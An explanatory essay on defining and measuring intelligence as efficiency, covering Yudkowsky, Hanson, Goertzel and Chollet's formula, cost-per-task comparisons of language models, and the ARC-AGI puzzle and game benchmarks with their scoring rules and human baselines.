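The idea spread through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon used the definition in 2012, and MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) explains general intelligence as the capacity for efficient cross-domain optimization. *Playing Taboo with Intelligence* justifies the division by pointing out that a gift of ten billion dollars from Bill Gates would make a person more powerful but not more intelligent. *What is Intelligence?* (Muehlhauser, 2013) uses the same ratio and calls it imprecise but good enough for MIRI's work.

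The formula has to count resources used rather than resources owned. Otherwise, a person given a billion dollars would count as less intelligent before spending any of it, even if they could still fix a bicycle for the same $5 as before.

One suggestion for the agent that loses its legs is to separate what helps an agent choose from what gives it more choices. Money and legs both widen the set of actions an agent can take, so a tester could hold that set constant and compare how well different agents choose from it, without having to assign a value to legs. This method doesn't account for memory and processing speed, which affect how an agent chooses.

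Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, offers a more formal version. Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher who has worked on general-purpose systems since the 1990s. His starting point was Legg and Hutter's formula, but he wanted something closer to people and practical machines, which are somewhat specialized. His first measure, *pragmatic general intelligence*, is an agent's ability to achieve goals in environments, where some goals and environments count as more likely than others. His second, *efficient pragmatic general intelligence*, adjusts this for the computation the agent uses along the way. In simplified form, the calculation is:

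Efficient intelligence = Σ (probability of the environment and goal) × (how well the agent achieves the goal) ÷ (computation used)

The sum covers every combination of environment and goal. Unlike Yudkowsky's formula, Goertzel's specifies the resource and the weight of each task. Goertzel also describes a way to estimate these quantities by observing a real system, and a separate measure of how general the system is. The formula doesn't determine the probabilities used as weights, so they still have to be chosen.

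Anyone who averages over several tasks also has to decide whether to divide before or after averaging. Suppose two systems each complete the same two tasks, which count equally. The first uses 1 unit of computation on one task and 100 on the other. The second uses 10 on each.

| Method | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Divide on each task, then average | 0.505 | 0.1 |
| Add up the tasks, then divide by total computation | 0.02 | 0.1 |

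The first system comes out far ahead under the first method, because one success that used very little computation dominates the average, but far behind under the second. A buyer who pays for all the computation would care about the total.

Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, holds that no single number, or even a list of numbers, can capture intelligence in general. He regards skill at achieving goals as one of several aspects that researchers can measure, along with growth and others. He still thinks that limited resources are central to how real minds work, and that a practical mind needs different kinds of learning that can help each other when one gets stuck.

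Bounded optimality accounts for resources without dividing by them. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) credits the idea to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It builds the limits of a real computer into the definition of optimality: a program is optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine. Because the resources are fixed at the start, there is no need to decide how to weigh memory against performance.

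### Two systems whose curves cross

Two hypothetical systems, A and B, search for good solutions to the same problem. With 1 unit of a resource, A reaches 10 bits and B reaches 4. With 100 units, A reaches 12 bits and B reaches 20. The middle row of the table assumes that each system gains the same number of bits every time its resources increase tenfold.

| Resource units | A's result | B's result | A's bits per unit | B's bits per unit |
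|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 bits | 4 bits | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 bits | 12 bits | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 12 bits | 20 bits | 0.12 | 0.20 |

A is better on a small budget and B on a large one, and under this assumption they are equal at about 7 units. Reporting one ratio for each system hides this. If a tester runs A on 1 unit and B on 100, because their owners normally use those budgets, A gets 10 and B gets 0.2. A looks 50 times more intelligent, although its solution is one in about a thousand and B's is one in about a million.

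A's ratio falls from 10 to 0.12 as its budget grows, even though A is the same system and finds better solutions with the larger budget. Both systems get their best ratio at their smallest budget, so the ratio tends to be higher for weak systems that use few resources. An extreme case is a program that picks one outcome at random. It reaches about 1.4 bits on average, because a random pick is sometimes lucky. If it uses a thousandth of a unit, its ratio is about 1,400 bits per unit, which is 140 times A's best.

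Yudkowsky saw part of this problem. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* compares a mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion computer operations with one that gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both get the same number of bits per operation, but he thought the second was probably the better design. The arithmetic supports his view, because random guessing would need about a trillion tries to reach 40 bits and a trillion trillion to reach 80, while the second mind needs only twice as many operations as the first.

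He admitted that dividing by total resources was "handwaving", meant mainly as a reminder to pay attention to resource use. He said he might have to settle for a *partial ordering*, in which one system ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs have no ranking. A and B can't be ranked this way. A third system that reached 12 bits with 1 unit and 25 bits with 100 would rank above both without any need for a ratio, because it would do better than either of them with each of those amounts.

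### Hanson's production function

Hanson objected to the division from the start. He proposed a *production function* instead, which economists use to describe how much a factory or farm produces with each combination of inputs. For an AI system, the function would give the output on a particular task for each combination of computing time, memory, data and whatever else matters, including features of the system's design.

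A made-up route planner shows what this adds. The table gives the quality of its routes in bits.

| Computing time | 1 gigabyte of memory | 2 gigabytes of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6 | 6 |
| 2 hours | 7 | 11 |

Doubling the memory alone adds nothing, doubling the time alone adds 1 bit, and doubling both adds 5 bits. The value of a gigabyte therefore depends on how much time the planner has, and combining time and memory into one figure for "total resources" would discard that information. With a production function, a user can ask how much output rises when one input increases slightly and the others stay the same (the partial derivative).

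Yudkowsky answered that a partial derivative is also a division, of a little extra output by a little extra resource, and asked whether that was really much less naive. It is less naive in one important way, because it can take a different value at each budget. For A and B, the extra bits per extra unit would show that A has almost stopped improving while B is still gaining.

His other replies are stronger. Economists usually work with interchangeable goods, such as tons of steel, and use market prices to add up different goods. A mind's inputs and outputs are often unique. An essay that draws on a thousand memories doesn't use a thousand units of anything, and a second copy of the essay is worth very little. Using market prices just leaves the valuation to the people who set them, and a society whose investors have poor judgment will get poor prices. Prices inside a mind are also hard to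 interpret. If a system would give up two units of processing for one unit of memory, memory may really be twice as useful, or the system may be bad at using its processor.

Hanson agreed that choosing the categories was hard. Someone still has to group different tasks, group different inputs, and decide which inputs or features count as the system's "intelligence". But he thought that dividing by resources has the same difficulties and adds a further distortion.

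He seems right. A curve, even a rough one drawn from a few measurements, is more useful than a ratio for predicting what a system will do with more resources, though it doesn't give a single ranking. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) also moved in this direction. It recommends formalizing return-on-investment curves, which would show how much cognitive work results from investing in more computing power or better algorithms.

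### Whether costs belong in the goal

Some readers thought the word "efficient" was unnecessary, because a goal can already take into account the resources used. If the courier's goal is to deliver a parcel for under $5, an expensive delivery ranks low and scores few bits even without dividing by resources. Defining goals this way also allows for a capable system that deliberately uses more resources than one task needs, perhaps because it is handling several tasks together or because its owner cares about time and not fuel.

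A deadline can also make a score reflect resource limits. In the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power*, one critic complained that the original measure ignores these limits and so gives the highest score to exhaustive search, which checks every possible solution in turn. Another participant replied that exhaustive search scores highest only if it has unlimited time. A system that needs ten years to finish its search, but will be destroyed after one year if it has produced nothing, gets no bits. On this view, a program has a score only when its hardware and circumstances are specified.

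Dividing what a system achieves by the resources it uses works well when the system's own goal includes saving those resources. It stops working for evolution, because natural selection favors organisms that leave more descendants and nothing in that process penalizes taking a billion years. A tester who counts the years against evolution is adding a criterion that natural selection lacks. That may be sensible, since someone choosing between two systems usually cares how much they use, even if saving resources isn't part of either system's goal. But the tester should then say that the ranking reflects the tester's own preferences.

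### Systems that can use more resources

Another objection is that making good use of large resources is itself an important ability. One critic of Yudkowsky's definition imagined two AIs, one that runs on a supercomputer and thinks at a third-grade level, and one that runs on a phone and thinks at a second-grade level with a thousandth of the resources. Most people would still call the one on the supercomputer more intelligent.

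Suppose a developer doubles an AI's optimization power by tripling its resources, and does this ten times. The AI now has 1,024 times its original power and uses 59,049 times its original resources, so its ratio of power to resources has fallen to less than 2% of what it was. By the definition, it has become much less intelligent, although it may now be able to do things the original could not.

This objection has become more pressing because developers have improved language models largely by *scaling*, which means training bigger models on more data with more computation. Another critic argued that, in hindsight, the researcher who wanted to count memory and processing speed had a point. Yudkowsky's reply to that researcher compared two systems doing the same task. But a system with more memory and speed can often do tasks that the smaller one can't do at all, and on those tasks we can't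 compare the resources the two systems use.

Some systems can't use extra resources to do anything new. Deep Blue with a hundred times the hardware would have played better chess but still done nothing else. One reader, commenting on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, therefore suggested treating scalability as a separate dimension of intelligence. By that standard B beats A, because B gains 16 bits when resources rise from 1 unit to 100, while A gains only 2. Efficiency still matters for a system that scales well, because a more efficient design achieves more with the same resources.

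### Scores and costs of current models

Companies that buy access to language models usually pay by the *token*, a short piece of text such as a word or part of a word. SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* argues that they should look at the cost per task instead. Its example is Anthropic's Mythos, which may cost five times as much per token as Anthropic's Opus model. The difference per task is much smaller because Mythos can solve the same problem with fewer tokens. If it needed a quarter as many, for instance, a task would cost only 25% more.

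Counting by task still leaves more than one way to rank the models. Artificial Analysis, which independently tests AI models, publishes results for GDP.pdf, a Surge AI benchmark of reasoning over professional documents. An attempt passes only if it meets every grading criterion.

| Ranked by | First place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that pass | Gemini 4 Neon (High) | 33.4% |
| Lowest cost per task | K2 Horizon 375B A23B | $0.00 after rounding |
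| Fewest output tokens | Llama 4 Maverick | 5,200 |

Each ranking has a different leader. Dividing the pass rate by the cost wouldn't determine which model is best overall, partly because the lowest costs round to zero. A model that costs a tenth of a cent per task and one that costs four-tenths of a cent would both appear as $0.00, but if their pass rates were equal, the first model's ratio would be four times the second's.

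Even when costs are known exactly, dividing by them can favor cheap, weak systems. Suppose one model passes 3% of attempts at a tenth of a cent each, and another passes 33% at ten cents each. The first gets about nine times as many passes per dollar. That could be a good deal for a company that can recognize correct answers quickly and reliably, since it could run the cheap model repeatedly. A law firm that has to pay someone to check every answer would probably choose the second, because with the first it would have to check about 33 answers to find one correct one.

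## Measuring how efficiently a system learns

A low cost per correct answer shows little about a system's ability to learn, because its developers may have already trained it on thousands of tasks like the ones in the test. Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence counts this training as a resource.

### Buying skill

To show how much skill developers can produce with data alone, Chollet describes a program that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, each with a suitable move. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and makes the move stored with it. With enough data it can play almost any game well, but it never gets better at handling situations unlike those it has stored.

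OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, had a similar weakness. It beat top human players after training on 45,000 years of play. Once OpenAI let the public play against it, non-champions needed only days to find strategies that reliably beat it. It could also use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, while a strong human player can do well with an unfamiliar character on the first try.

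A system can also look adaptable because its developer adapted it to the test, as when a programmer writes tricks for the questions on an IQ test. Chollet therefore wants tests to use tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen.

### The formula

In Chollet's setup, a system trains on a task and produces a *skill program*, a fixed procedure for doing that task. Testers then run the skill program in new situations, and the system learns nothing more. For example, the system could be an algorithm that trains networks to play games, and the skill program would be the finished network for one game. Only the algorithm can be intelligent in Chollet's sense, however well the network plays.

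The intelligence of a system S is:

I(S) = Avg [ ω(T) × θ(T) × Σ p(C) × GD(S, T, C) ÷ (P(S, T) + E(S, T, C)) ]

- Avg is the average over every task T in the *scope*, which is the set of tasks that the tester values and the system can learn.
- θ(T) is the level of skill at which the tester considers the task solved.
- ω(T) is the *task value*, meaning how much the tester cares about reaching that level. A tester interested in human-like intelligence would give no value to tasks that people never face.
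- C is a *curriculum*, the sequence of situations, responses and feedback that the system goes through in training, and p(C) is its probability. Σ adds up only the curricula that bring the system to the required level, so a system that gets there half the time earns about half the credit.
- GD is *generalization difficulty*, a number from 0 to 1. It is high when the behavior needed in the test differs a lot from the simplest behavior that worked in training.
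- P is the system's priors, measured as the share of the solution that it already has when training starts.
- E is its experience, measured as the relevant new information it receives in training, relative to the size of the solution.

Chollet defines GD, P and E using Kolmogorov complexity, which he writes as H(x). H(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y. The "solution" below is the shortest skill program that reaches the required level, and the "training solution" is the shortest one that does as well as possible in training.

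GD = H(solution | training solution, S at the start) ÷ H(solution)

P = [H(solution) − H(solution | S at the start)] ÷ H(solution)

E = Σ [H(solution | S now) − H(solution | S now, new data)] ÷ H(solution)

The sum in the last line runs over the steps of training.

Chollet explains generalization difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if greater than 0". The test point, −0.1, is labeled "true", so the shortest rule fails. A longer program that remembers both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. If the shortest rule had also worked on the test point, the generalization difficulty would have been zero, and the learner would have received no credit for the task.

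Only knowledge relevant to the task adds much to a system's priors, so knowing Shakespeare by heart barely counts against a language model on a geometry task. Noisy or repetitive training doesn't count against a system either, but slow learning does. If one system learns everything it needs in ten steps and another takes 100, Chollet counts ten steps of experience for the first and all 100 for the second.

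A system's scope includes only tasks it can learn, so the tasks it can't learn don't lower its average. A system that could learn only one kind of card game might score very well on its own scope. Chollet therefore compares two systems only on tasks that both can learn, at a level of skill that both can reach.

### Two learners with the same score

Suppose two learners, X and Y, always reach the required level on a single task, and the task's value times the required level equals 1.

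| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization difficulty | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Priors | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Experience | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) | 1.0 | 0.5 |

X and Y would score equally on a test of skill alone, but by Chollet's measure X is twice as intelligent, because it reached the same skill with half as much information. Y's priors and experience add up to 1, so Y received as much relevant information as the whole solution contains.

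Giving both learners a difficulty of 0.5 is a simplification, because generalization difficulty depends on what the system knows at the start. Y's priors of 0.6 leave 40% of the solution unexplained. The difficulty is the part still unexplained once Y also has the training solution, so it can't be more than about 0.4. Y's true result is therefore at most 0.4. Built-in knowledge lowers the result both by reducing the difficulty and by adding to the information used.

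The ranking can also depend on the required level of skill. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, imagines one student who learns quickly until mastering 90% of a subject and then slows down, and another who starts slowly but is faster from that point on. Fixing the level of skill, as Chollet does, gives a definite ranking for each level, but a tester who sets it at 80% could rank the students differently from one who sets it at 99%. The same problem arises when the curves of two systems with different budgets cross.

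### What nobody can calculate, and what the formula leaves out

Nobody can calculate an exact score, because Chollet's formula, like Legg and Hutter's, depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable. The formula also subtracts and divides complexities, so overestimating one can raise or lower the score. The tester would need to know the probability of every curriculum, and the scope may contain infinitely many tasks. Chollet suggests that researchers aim for a computable approximation. He considers it impractical to measure priors fully, and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors.

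The formula counts information and no other resource. Chollet discusses several others that a researcher could add:

- the computation that the system uses to produce a skill program, and the computation that the skill program then uses
- the time the system takes
- the energy it uses
- the risk it runs while learning, which matters a great deal to an animal exploring somewhere new

He left them out because he thought efficiency with information was the most useful target for research in 2019. He adds that it often goes along with saving energy and avoiding risk. For example, an animal that learns from one bad berry can avoid eating more of them. The link is much weaker for computers. A program that tries a billion possible rules on three examples uses very little information but a lot of computation, which the formula doesn't count.

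### The grid puzzles

Chollet published his definition with a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one puzzle the rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern, and in another it is to make a diagonal line bounce off a red obstacle. The test-taker has to work out the rule, then choose the height and width of the missing grid in a new pair and fill it in.

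| Part of the formula | How ARC-AGI-1 approximates it |
|---|---|
| Scope | Puzzles made of grids up to 30 cells wide and high, in ten colors |
| Task value | Every puzzle counts the same |
| Required skill | Every cell must be right, within three tries |
| Priors | Puzzles rely only on "core knowledge", such as objects, counting, simple geometry and the idea that some things pursue goals |
| Experience | 3.3 examples per puzzle on average |
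| Generalization difficulty | Every puzzle is different, and the testers keep 200 of them private |

The score is the share of puzzles solved, with no adjustment for priors or experience, so it indicates efficiency only if all test-takers have roughly the same priors and experience. Chollet acknowledged that he had no measure of how much generalization each puzzle required, and no evidence yet that the scores predicted anything outside the test. He also thought a better test would let the test-taker keep asking for new cases and would count how much feedback it needed.

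ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but harder rules, and its puzzles often combine several of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve one from ARC-AGI-2. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the benchmarks and holds competitions with cash prizes.

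### o3's result and its cost

Machines struggled with the puzzles for several years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024 the foundation tested a preview of o3, an OpenAI model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. The foundation ran the model on 100 non-public puzzles at two levels of computation.

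| Attempts per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |

The foundation paid people roughly $5 a puzzle. The larger run cost about $453,000 more than the smaller one and solved about 12 more puzzles, or around $38,000 for each extra puzzle. Chollet's formula would not include this expense. The model had the same training and saw the same examples in both runs, so the run that solved more would score higher.

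These costs were only estimates. OpenAI had not set a price for the preview, so the foundation used the prices of other OpenAI models and revised its estimates twice. Willison, in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, gave an early estimate of $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 costs way, way more than you think*, reported that the estimates rose sharply the following spring. Another table from ARC Prize lists the cheaper run at $200 a puzzle, with the same score of 75.7%. Dividing the score by the cost would make the model look nearly eight times as efficient at $26 a puzzle as at $200, although only the assumed prices had changed.

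The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released model scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low setting and 53% at its medium setting, and neither setting scored above 3% on ARC-AGI-2. The high setting scored 60.8% on ARC-AGI-1 at a cost of $0.50 a puzzle.

### Later scores and the human baseline

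Scores on ARC-AGI-2 then rose quickly. The best competition entry of 2025 reached 24%. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at $1.90 a puzzle and that Google's Gemini Deep Think later scored 85%.

The benchmark's leaderboard gives people a score of 100%. According to the post, this means that at least two of the nine or ten people who usually tried each puzzle solved it at least in part, and it isn't any individual's score. On average, about 4.8 people solved each puzzle in the set used for the leaderboard, so the average person probably solved 53% of the puzzles or fewer. By that estimate, the best models have passed the average participant.

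The participants' average shows how a group of people did under particular conditions, and a careful person with more time might do much better. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each puzzle they solved, so they had a financial reason to skip the hard ones. Some puzzles may also have more than one reasonable answer.

### Models that trained on the puzzles

High scores on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 are weaker evidence of efficient learning if the models were trained on similar puzzles. OpenAI told the foundation that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. This was allowed, since the training set exists for that purpose, but the foundation hadn't tested a version without this training and couldn't tell how much it had helped.

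A test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think turned up less direct evidence. Models receive ARC-AGI puzzles as grids of numbers, each standing for a color. The testers' instructions didn't mention ARC-AGI or explain the color code, but the model's written reasoning correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as a strong sign that the model's training data contained many ARC-AGI puzzles. The match doesn't show that the model had seen the private puzzles, since the model could have learned the code from public examples on the web.

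A developer can gain an advantage without seeing the private puzzles. A model can generate new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check its answers and train on the successful reasoning. It can repeat this millions of times, until most of the private puzzles resemble ones it has practiced. The foundation believes something like this has happened with the leading models, whether or not their developers intended it.

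In Chollet's terms, the developers have bought skill again. If hidden practice had raised learner X's priors from 0.2 to 0.5, its result would fall from 1.0 to about 0.63, but its puzzle score would stay the same. (Whether a model's general training counts as priors or experience is a separate question, which matters when comparing it with a person's upbringing.)

Practice is unlikely to be the whole explanation. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the newest language models as of March 2026 still did poorly even on ARC-AGI-1 when they answered without reasoning first. The models that do well seem to need both training and extra computation during the test. The foundation responded by making its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, out of unfamiliar games and advising other testers to make their private tasks clearly different from the public ones.

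### Whether the puzzles measure one aptitude

A system could be good at grid puzzles and bad at learning anything else. Dhar and colleagues found that puzzle scores were a poor guide to practical tasks, which supports this worry. Chollet had expected that a program that could solve the puzzles as well as people do could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He argued that people's scores on similar tests predict how well they do at other mental work. But he called this expectation highly speculative and compared it to the hope in the 1970s that a chess program would reveal how people think.

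The foundation has a better argument from history. ARC-AGI-1 scores stayed low while developers made language models bigger, and jumped when models began to reason before answering. The same models later became useful for programming. This suggests that the scores reflected a real change in the models, although it is only one case and the foundation is describing its own benchmark. This history doesn't show that a model scoring 85% learns new jobs faster than one scoring 60%.

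### Whether human-like priors favor people

The rules behind the puzzles use ideas that come easily to people. Chollet himself describes how specialized these ideas are. People are very good at packing shapes in two dimensions, worse in three and practically helpless in four. They can find a nearly shortest route through a small set of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route. On a benchmark of four-dimensional puzzles, every person could score lower than a modest program.

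ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* argues that core knowledge is the fairest common ground. A test in English would favor people who speak it and models trained on it, while almost everyone understands objects and counting from an early age. But nobody has a definite list of what people are born knowing, and adults also bring years of experience with pictures and games to the test. People also see the test in color, while a model receives the colors as numbers.

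Chollet considers the human bias necessary, because every measure of intelligence needs a scope and human tasks are the only scope we know how to assess. This is reasonable if the aim is to build machines that learn what people learn. But a low score shows only that a system is inefficient at the kind of learning people are suited to, and it might still be efficient at something else.

### Whether a designer's knowledge can pass for efficiency

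AlexNot is a program that solves grid puzzles without a neural network, the kind of trained system behind language models. Case and Danger (2026) report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that it solves 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles. For each puzzle, AlexNot searches for a short program that reproduces the examples. There are too many programs to try them all, so pattern-matchers based on core knowledge guide the search toward promising ones. A puzzle takes 30 seconds of processor time and costs $0.000035.

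GPT-5.2 solves about four times as large a share of the leaderboard's puzzles as AlexNot does of its own set, at $1.90 per puzzle. AlexNot's score divided by its cost is almost 14,000 times higher, although the two results come from different sets of puzzles. But the cost of running AlexNot doesn't include the work of the two people who decided which patterns it should look for. If they chose well, the search is short partly because they had already done some of the thinking. ARC Prize says more generally that when a system has extensive knowledge of a task built in, its score measures the developer's cleverness.

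Chollet recommended building core knowledge into AI systems, and in 2019 he sketched a puzzle solver that works much like AlexNot, so AlexNot's design isn't cheating. But a pattern-matcher for symmetry could encode either general knowledge about shapes or a trick that suits this benchmark, and the score would be the same. The public puzzles are a weak check, because developers can look at them while they write the program. Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with the neural network that won the 2025 competition, and the pair scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard. That is better evidence, but the combined score alone doesn't show how much AlexNot contributed.

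A version called AlexNot-ODE rediscovers known equations in physics, the life sciences and business from small amounts of noisy data, which suggests that the basic method works on more than puzzles. How much of the efficiency can be attributed to the program depends on how much its developers had to change. The efficiency would clearly be the program's own if AlexNot could adapt to a new kind of problem without their help.

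The same problem applies to language models, whose developers supply knowledge through training instead of writing it by hand. A fair comparison would require knowing the priors of both systems, which nobody can calculate.

### Wang's definition

In 2019, the AI researcher Pei Wang defined intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment when it has too little knowledge and too few resources. Wang uses "adapt" to mean trying to make full use of what is available, so an intelligent system can still fail. Chen reports that 56% of researchers and engineers in a survey agreed or strongly agreed with this definition, more than with any of the other eight in the survey.

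The two runs of o3 show how Wang's definition differs from Chollet's. Chollet's formula counts the extra puzzles solved with 1,024 attempts but leaves out the computation they required. Under Wang's definition, what a system does when it lacks the computation or time for 1,024 attempts matters more. His definition covers computation and time as well as information, but it has no scale, so two people could accept it and still rank the same systems differently.

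Chen criticizes both approaches. He objects to learning efficiency because children learn more readily than adults, so by that measure people would become less intelligent as they grow up. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because Chollet wants to measure the ability to learn and treats what an adult already knows as a resource. Chen also says the definition assumes unlimited data and computation. He is wrong about the data, which the formula counts against the system, but right that the formula sets no limit on computation.

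He objects to adaptation mainly because it includes too much. Bacteria adapt, and migrating birds cope with the seasons partly by instinct. Wang's requirement of insufficient knowledge excludes some of these cases, because a bird that inherits its route already has the knowledge it needs. Chollet's formula gives a similar result, since an inherited route is a prior. Jumping spiders, which change how they hunt to suit their prey, are harder to exclude. But Chollet treats intelligence as a matter of degree, so a spider that can learn a little could get a low score.

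## A full measurement: people and AI models in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small video games. Players get no instructions, and the testers count each player's moves.

### Games without instructions

Each game appears on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help.

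In a game called ls20, the player carries a symbol through a maze. Some objects change the symbol when touched, and others refill a limited supply of energy. The player has to make the symbol match a target and reach the goal before the energy runs out, but has to discover all of this by playing. A language model is told only that it is playing a game, that it should win, and which actions are available. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people got the same information, and the testers told neither people nor models that this was an ARC Prize test.

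Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and teaches the basic moves, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed from each other. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined.

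Of the 135 games, 25 are public, and anyone can play them. ARC Prize tests commercial models on another 55, which are only *semi-private* because it has to send them to the companies' servers. It keeps the other 55 fully private for its competition.

### Why only actions count

Playing a game takes time and computation, and the player risks losing progress. *ARC-AGI-3* replaces all of these with one measure, *action efficiency*, which is based on the number of moves a player needs to solve a game it has never seen. Moves are easier to compare between people and models than thinking time is. Counting them also penalizes a system that tries everything until something works. Since each move shows the player how the game responds, the count is a rough measure of what Chollet's formula calls experience.

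The testers don't count reasoning as an action. A model can write thousands of words or run a calculation with a built-in tool before it presses a key, and the testers count one action. They don't count people's thinking either, but they asked people to finish after 20 minutes and stopped them at 30. The count also leaves out priors, so a model that has practiced on similar games gets full credit for needing fewer moves.

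### The scoring rule

ARC Prize scores each completed level with this formula:

Level score = (human baseline actions ÷ model's actions)²

The human baseline is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed the level. A model that needs twice as many actions gets 25%. Without the square it would get 50%, which ARC Prize considered too generous. A model scores zero on a level it doesn't complete, and it can't skip to the next one.

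The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on. The overall score is the plain average of the game scores.

Suppose a game has five levels, each with a human baseline of 10 actions. A model completes four of them and fails the fifth.

| Level and weight | Model's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
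| 2 | 10 | 100% | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 6.25% | 0.25 |
| 5 | Not completed | 0% | 0 |

The weights add up to 15 and the last column adds up to 4, so the game score is 4/15, or 26.7%. The score is lower than the share of levels the model completed, which was 80%, or 66.7% when later levels count for more. Multiplying by the ratio of human to model actions would lower the 66.7% to 36.7%, and squaring the ratio, as the score does, lowers it to 26.7%.

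To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, because finishing after that point would earn less than 4% for that level. But a stopped model also loses its chance at the later levels, which have the largest weights.

### The 115% cap

A model might find a shortcut and finish a 20-action level in two actions. Without a cap, that level would score 10,000% and outweigh the game's other levels. ARC Prize therefore limits the credit for each level, but its publications give different limits.

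The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows a level score of up to 132%. The paper's text and ARC Prize's scoring documentation both give the maximum as 115%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026), which describes a competition entry, applies the cap after squaring, so its maximum is also 115%. ARC Prize probably intends this order.

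If a model takes 8 actions on each of the first four levels in the example and 20 on the fifth, its game score is 85% with a 115% cap and 96.5% with a 132% cap.

Extra credit on one level can only make up for a weaker result on another level of the same game. A second cap limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed, so a model that finishes four of five levels can't get more than 66.7%, however few moves it makes. The overall score can't exceed 100%, so a model that matches the baseline everywhere and one that needs half as many moves would get the same score.

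### How people did

ARC Prize reports results for 458 members of the public, who came to a test center in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. (The April version of the benchmark paper counts 486 people and 414 candidate games, many more games than ARC Prize kept.) About ten people tried each game. Each person had one attempt at a game they had never seen before, so the results show how people learn a new game.

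Participants earned $5 for each game they solved, regardless of how many moves they made, so they had little financial reason to look for shorter solutions, though some restarted levels to find them. People who were trying to save moves might have set a baseline that was harder to match. Models aren't told how they will be scored either, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

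ARC Prize describes the games as "100% solvable by humans", which means that at least two people completed each one. All ten people who tried r11l completed it, but only two of 14 completed bp35. Across the 25 public games, people completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

Unfinished games still earn partial credit. OpenAI estimates from the published records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. A forum commenter, momom2, read the averages off ARC Prize's charts with an AI model's help and estimated that they lie between 40% and 80%. A model that scores 50% on the public games may therefore be about as good as the average participant, although the benchmark's listed score for "humans" is 100%.

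The baseline is stricter than a median of everyone who played, because it leaves out people who failed the level. If five people out of ten finish a level, the third-best finisher sets the baseline, and seven of the ten do worse.

momom2 calls the launch claim, that people can solve 100% of the games and models score below 1%, "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its statistics to get a striking result. People score 100% by definition, while the squared penalty pushes slower players toward zero. This is a fair criticism of how ARC Prize presented the gap, but the gap wasn't only a product of the scoring rule. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, tested newer models on the public games in the official harness. No model completed more than six of the 25, or 24%, which is still well below the 42% for people.

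### Moving the human baseline

At launch, the baseline for each level came from the second-best person instead of the median. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, leaving out the top player was meant to exclude unusually good runs while keeping a realistic standard of competent play. The baseline changed to the median on April 14, 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The cap for each level rose from 100% to 115% the same day.

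ARC Prize gave two reasons. The second-best result could depend on luck, because in at least one level an unlucky early choice made it impossible to finish in the fewest possible moves. And under the old cap, someone could beat the baseline easily on every level but one and still score below 100%.

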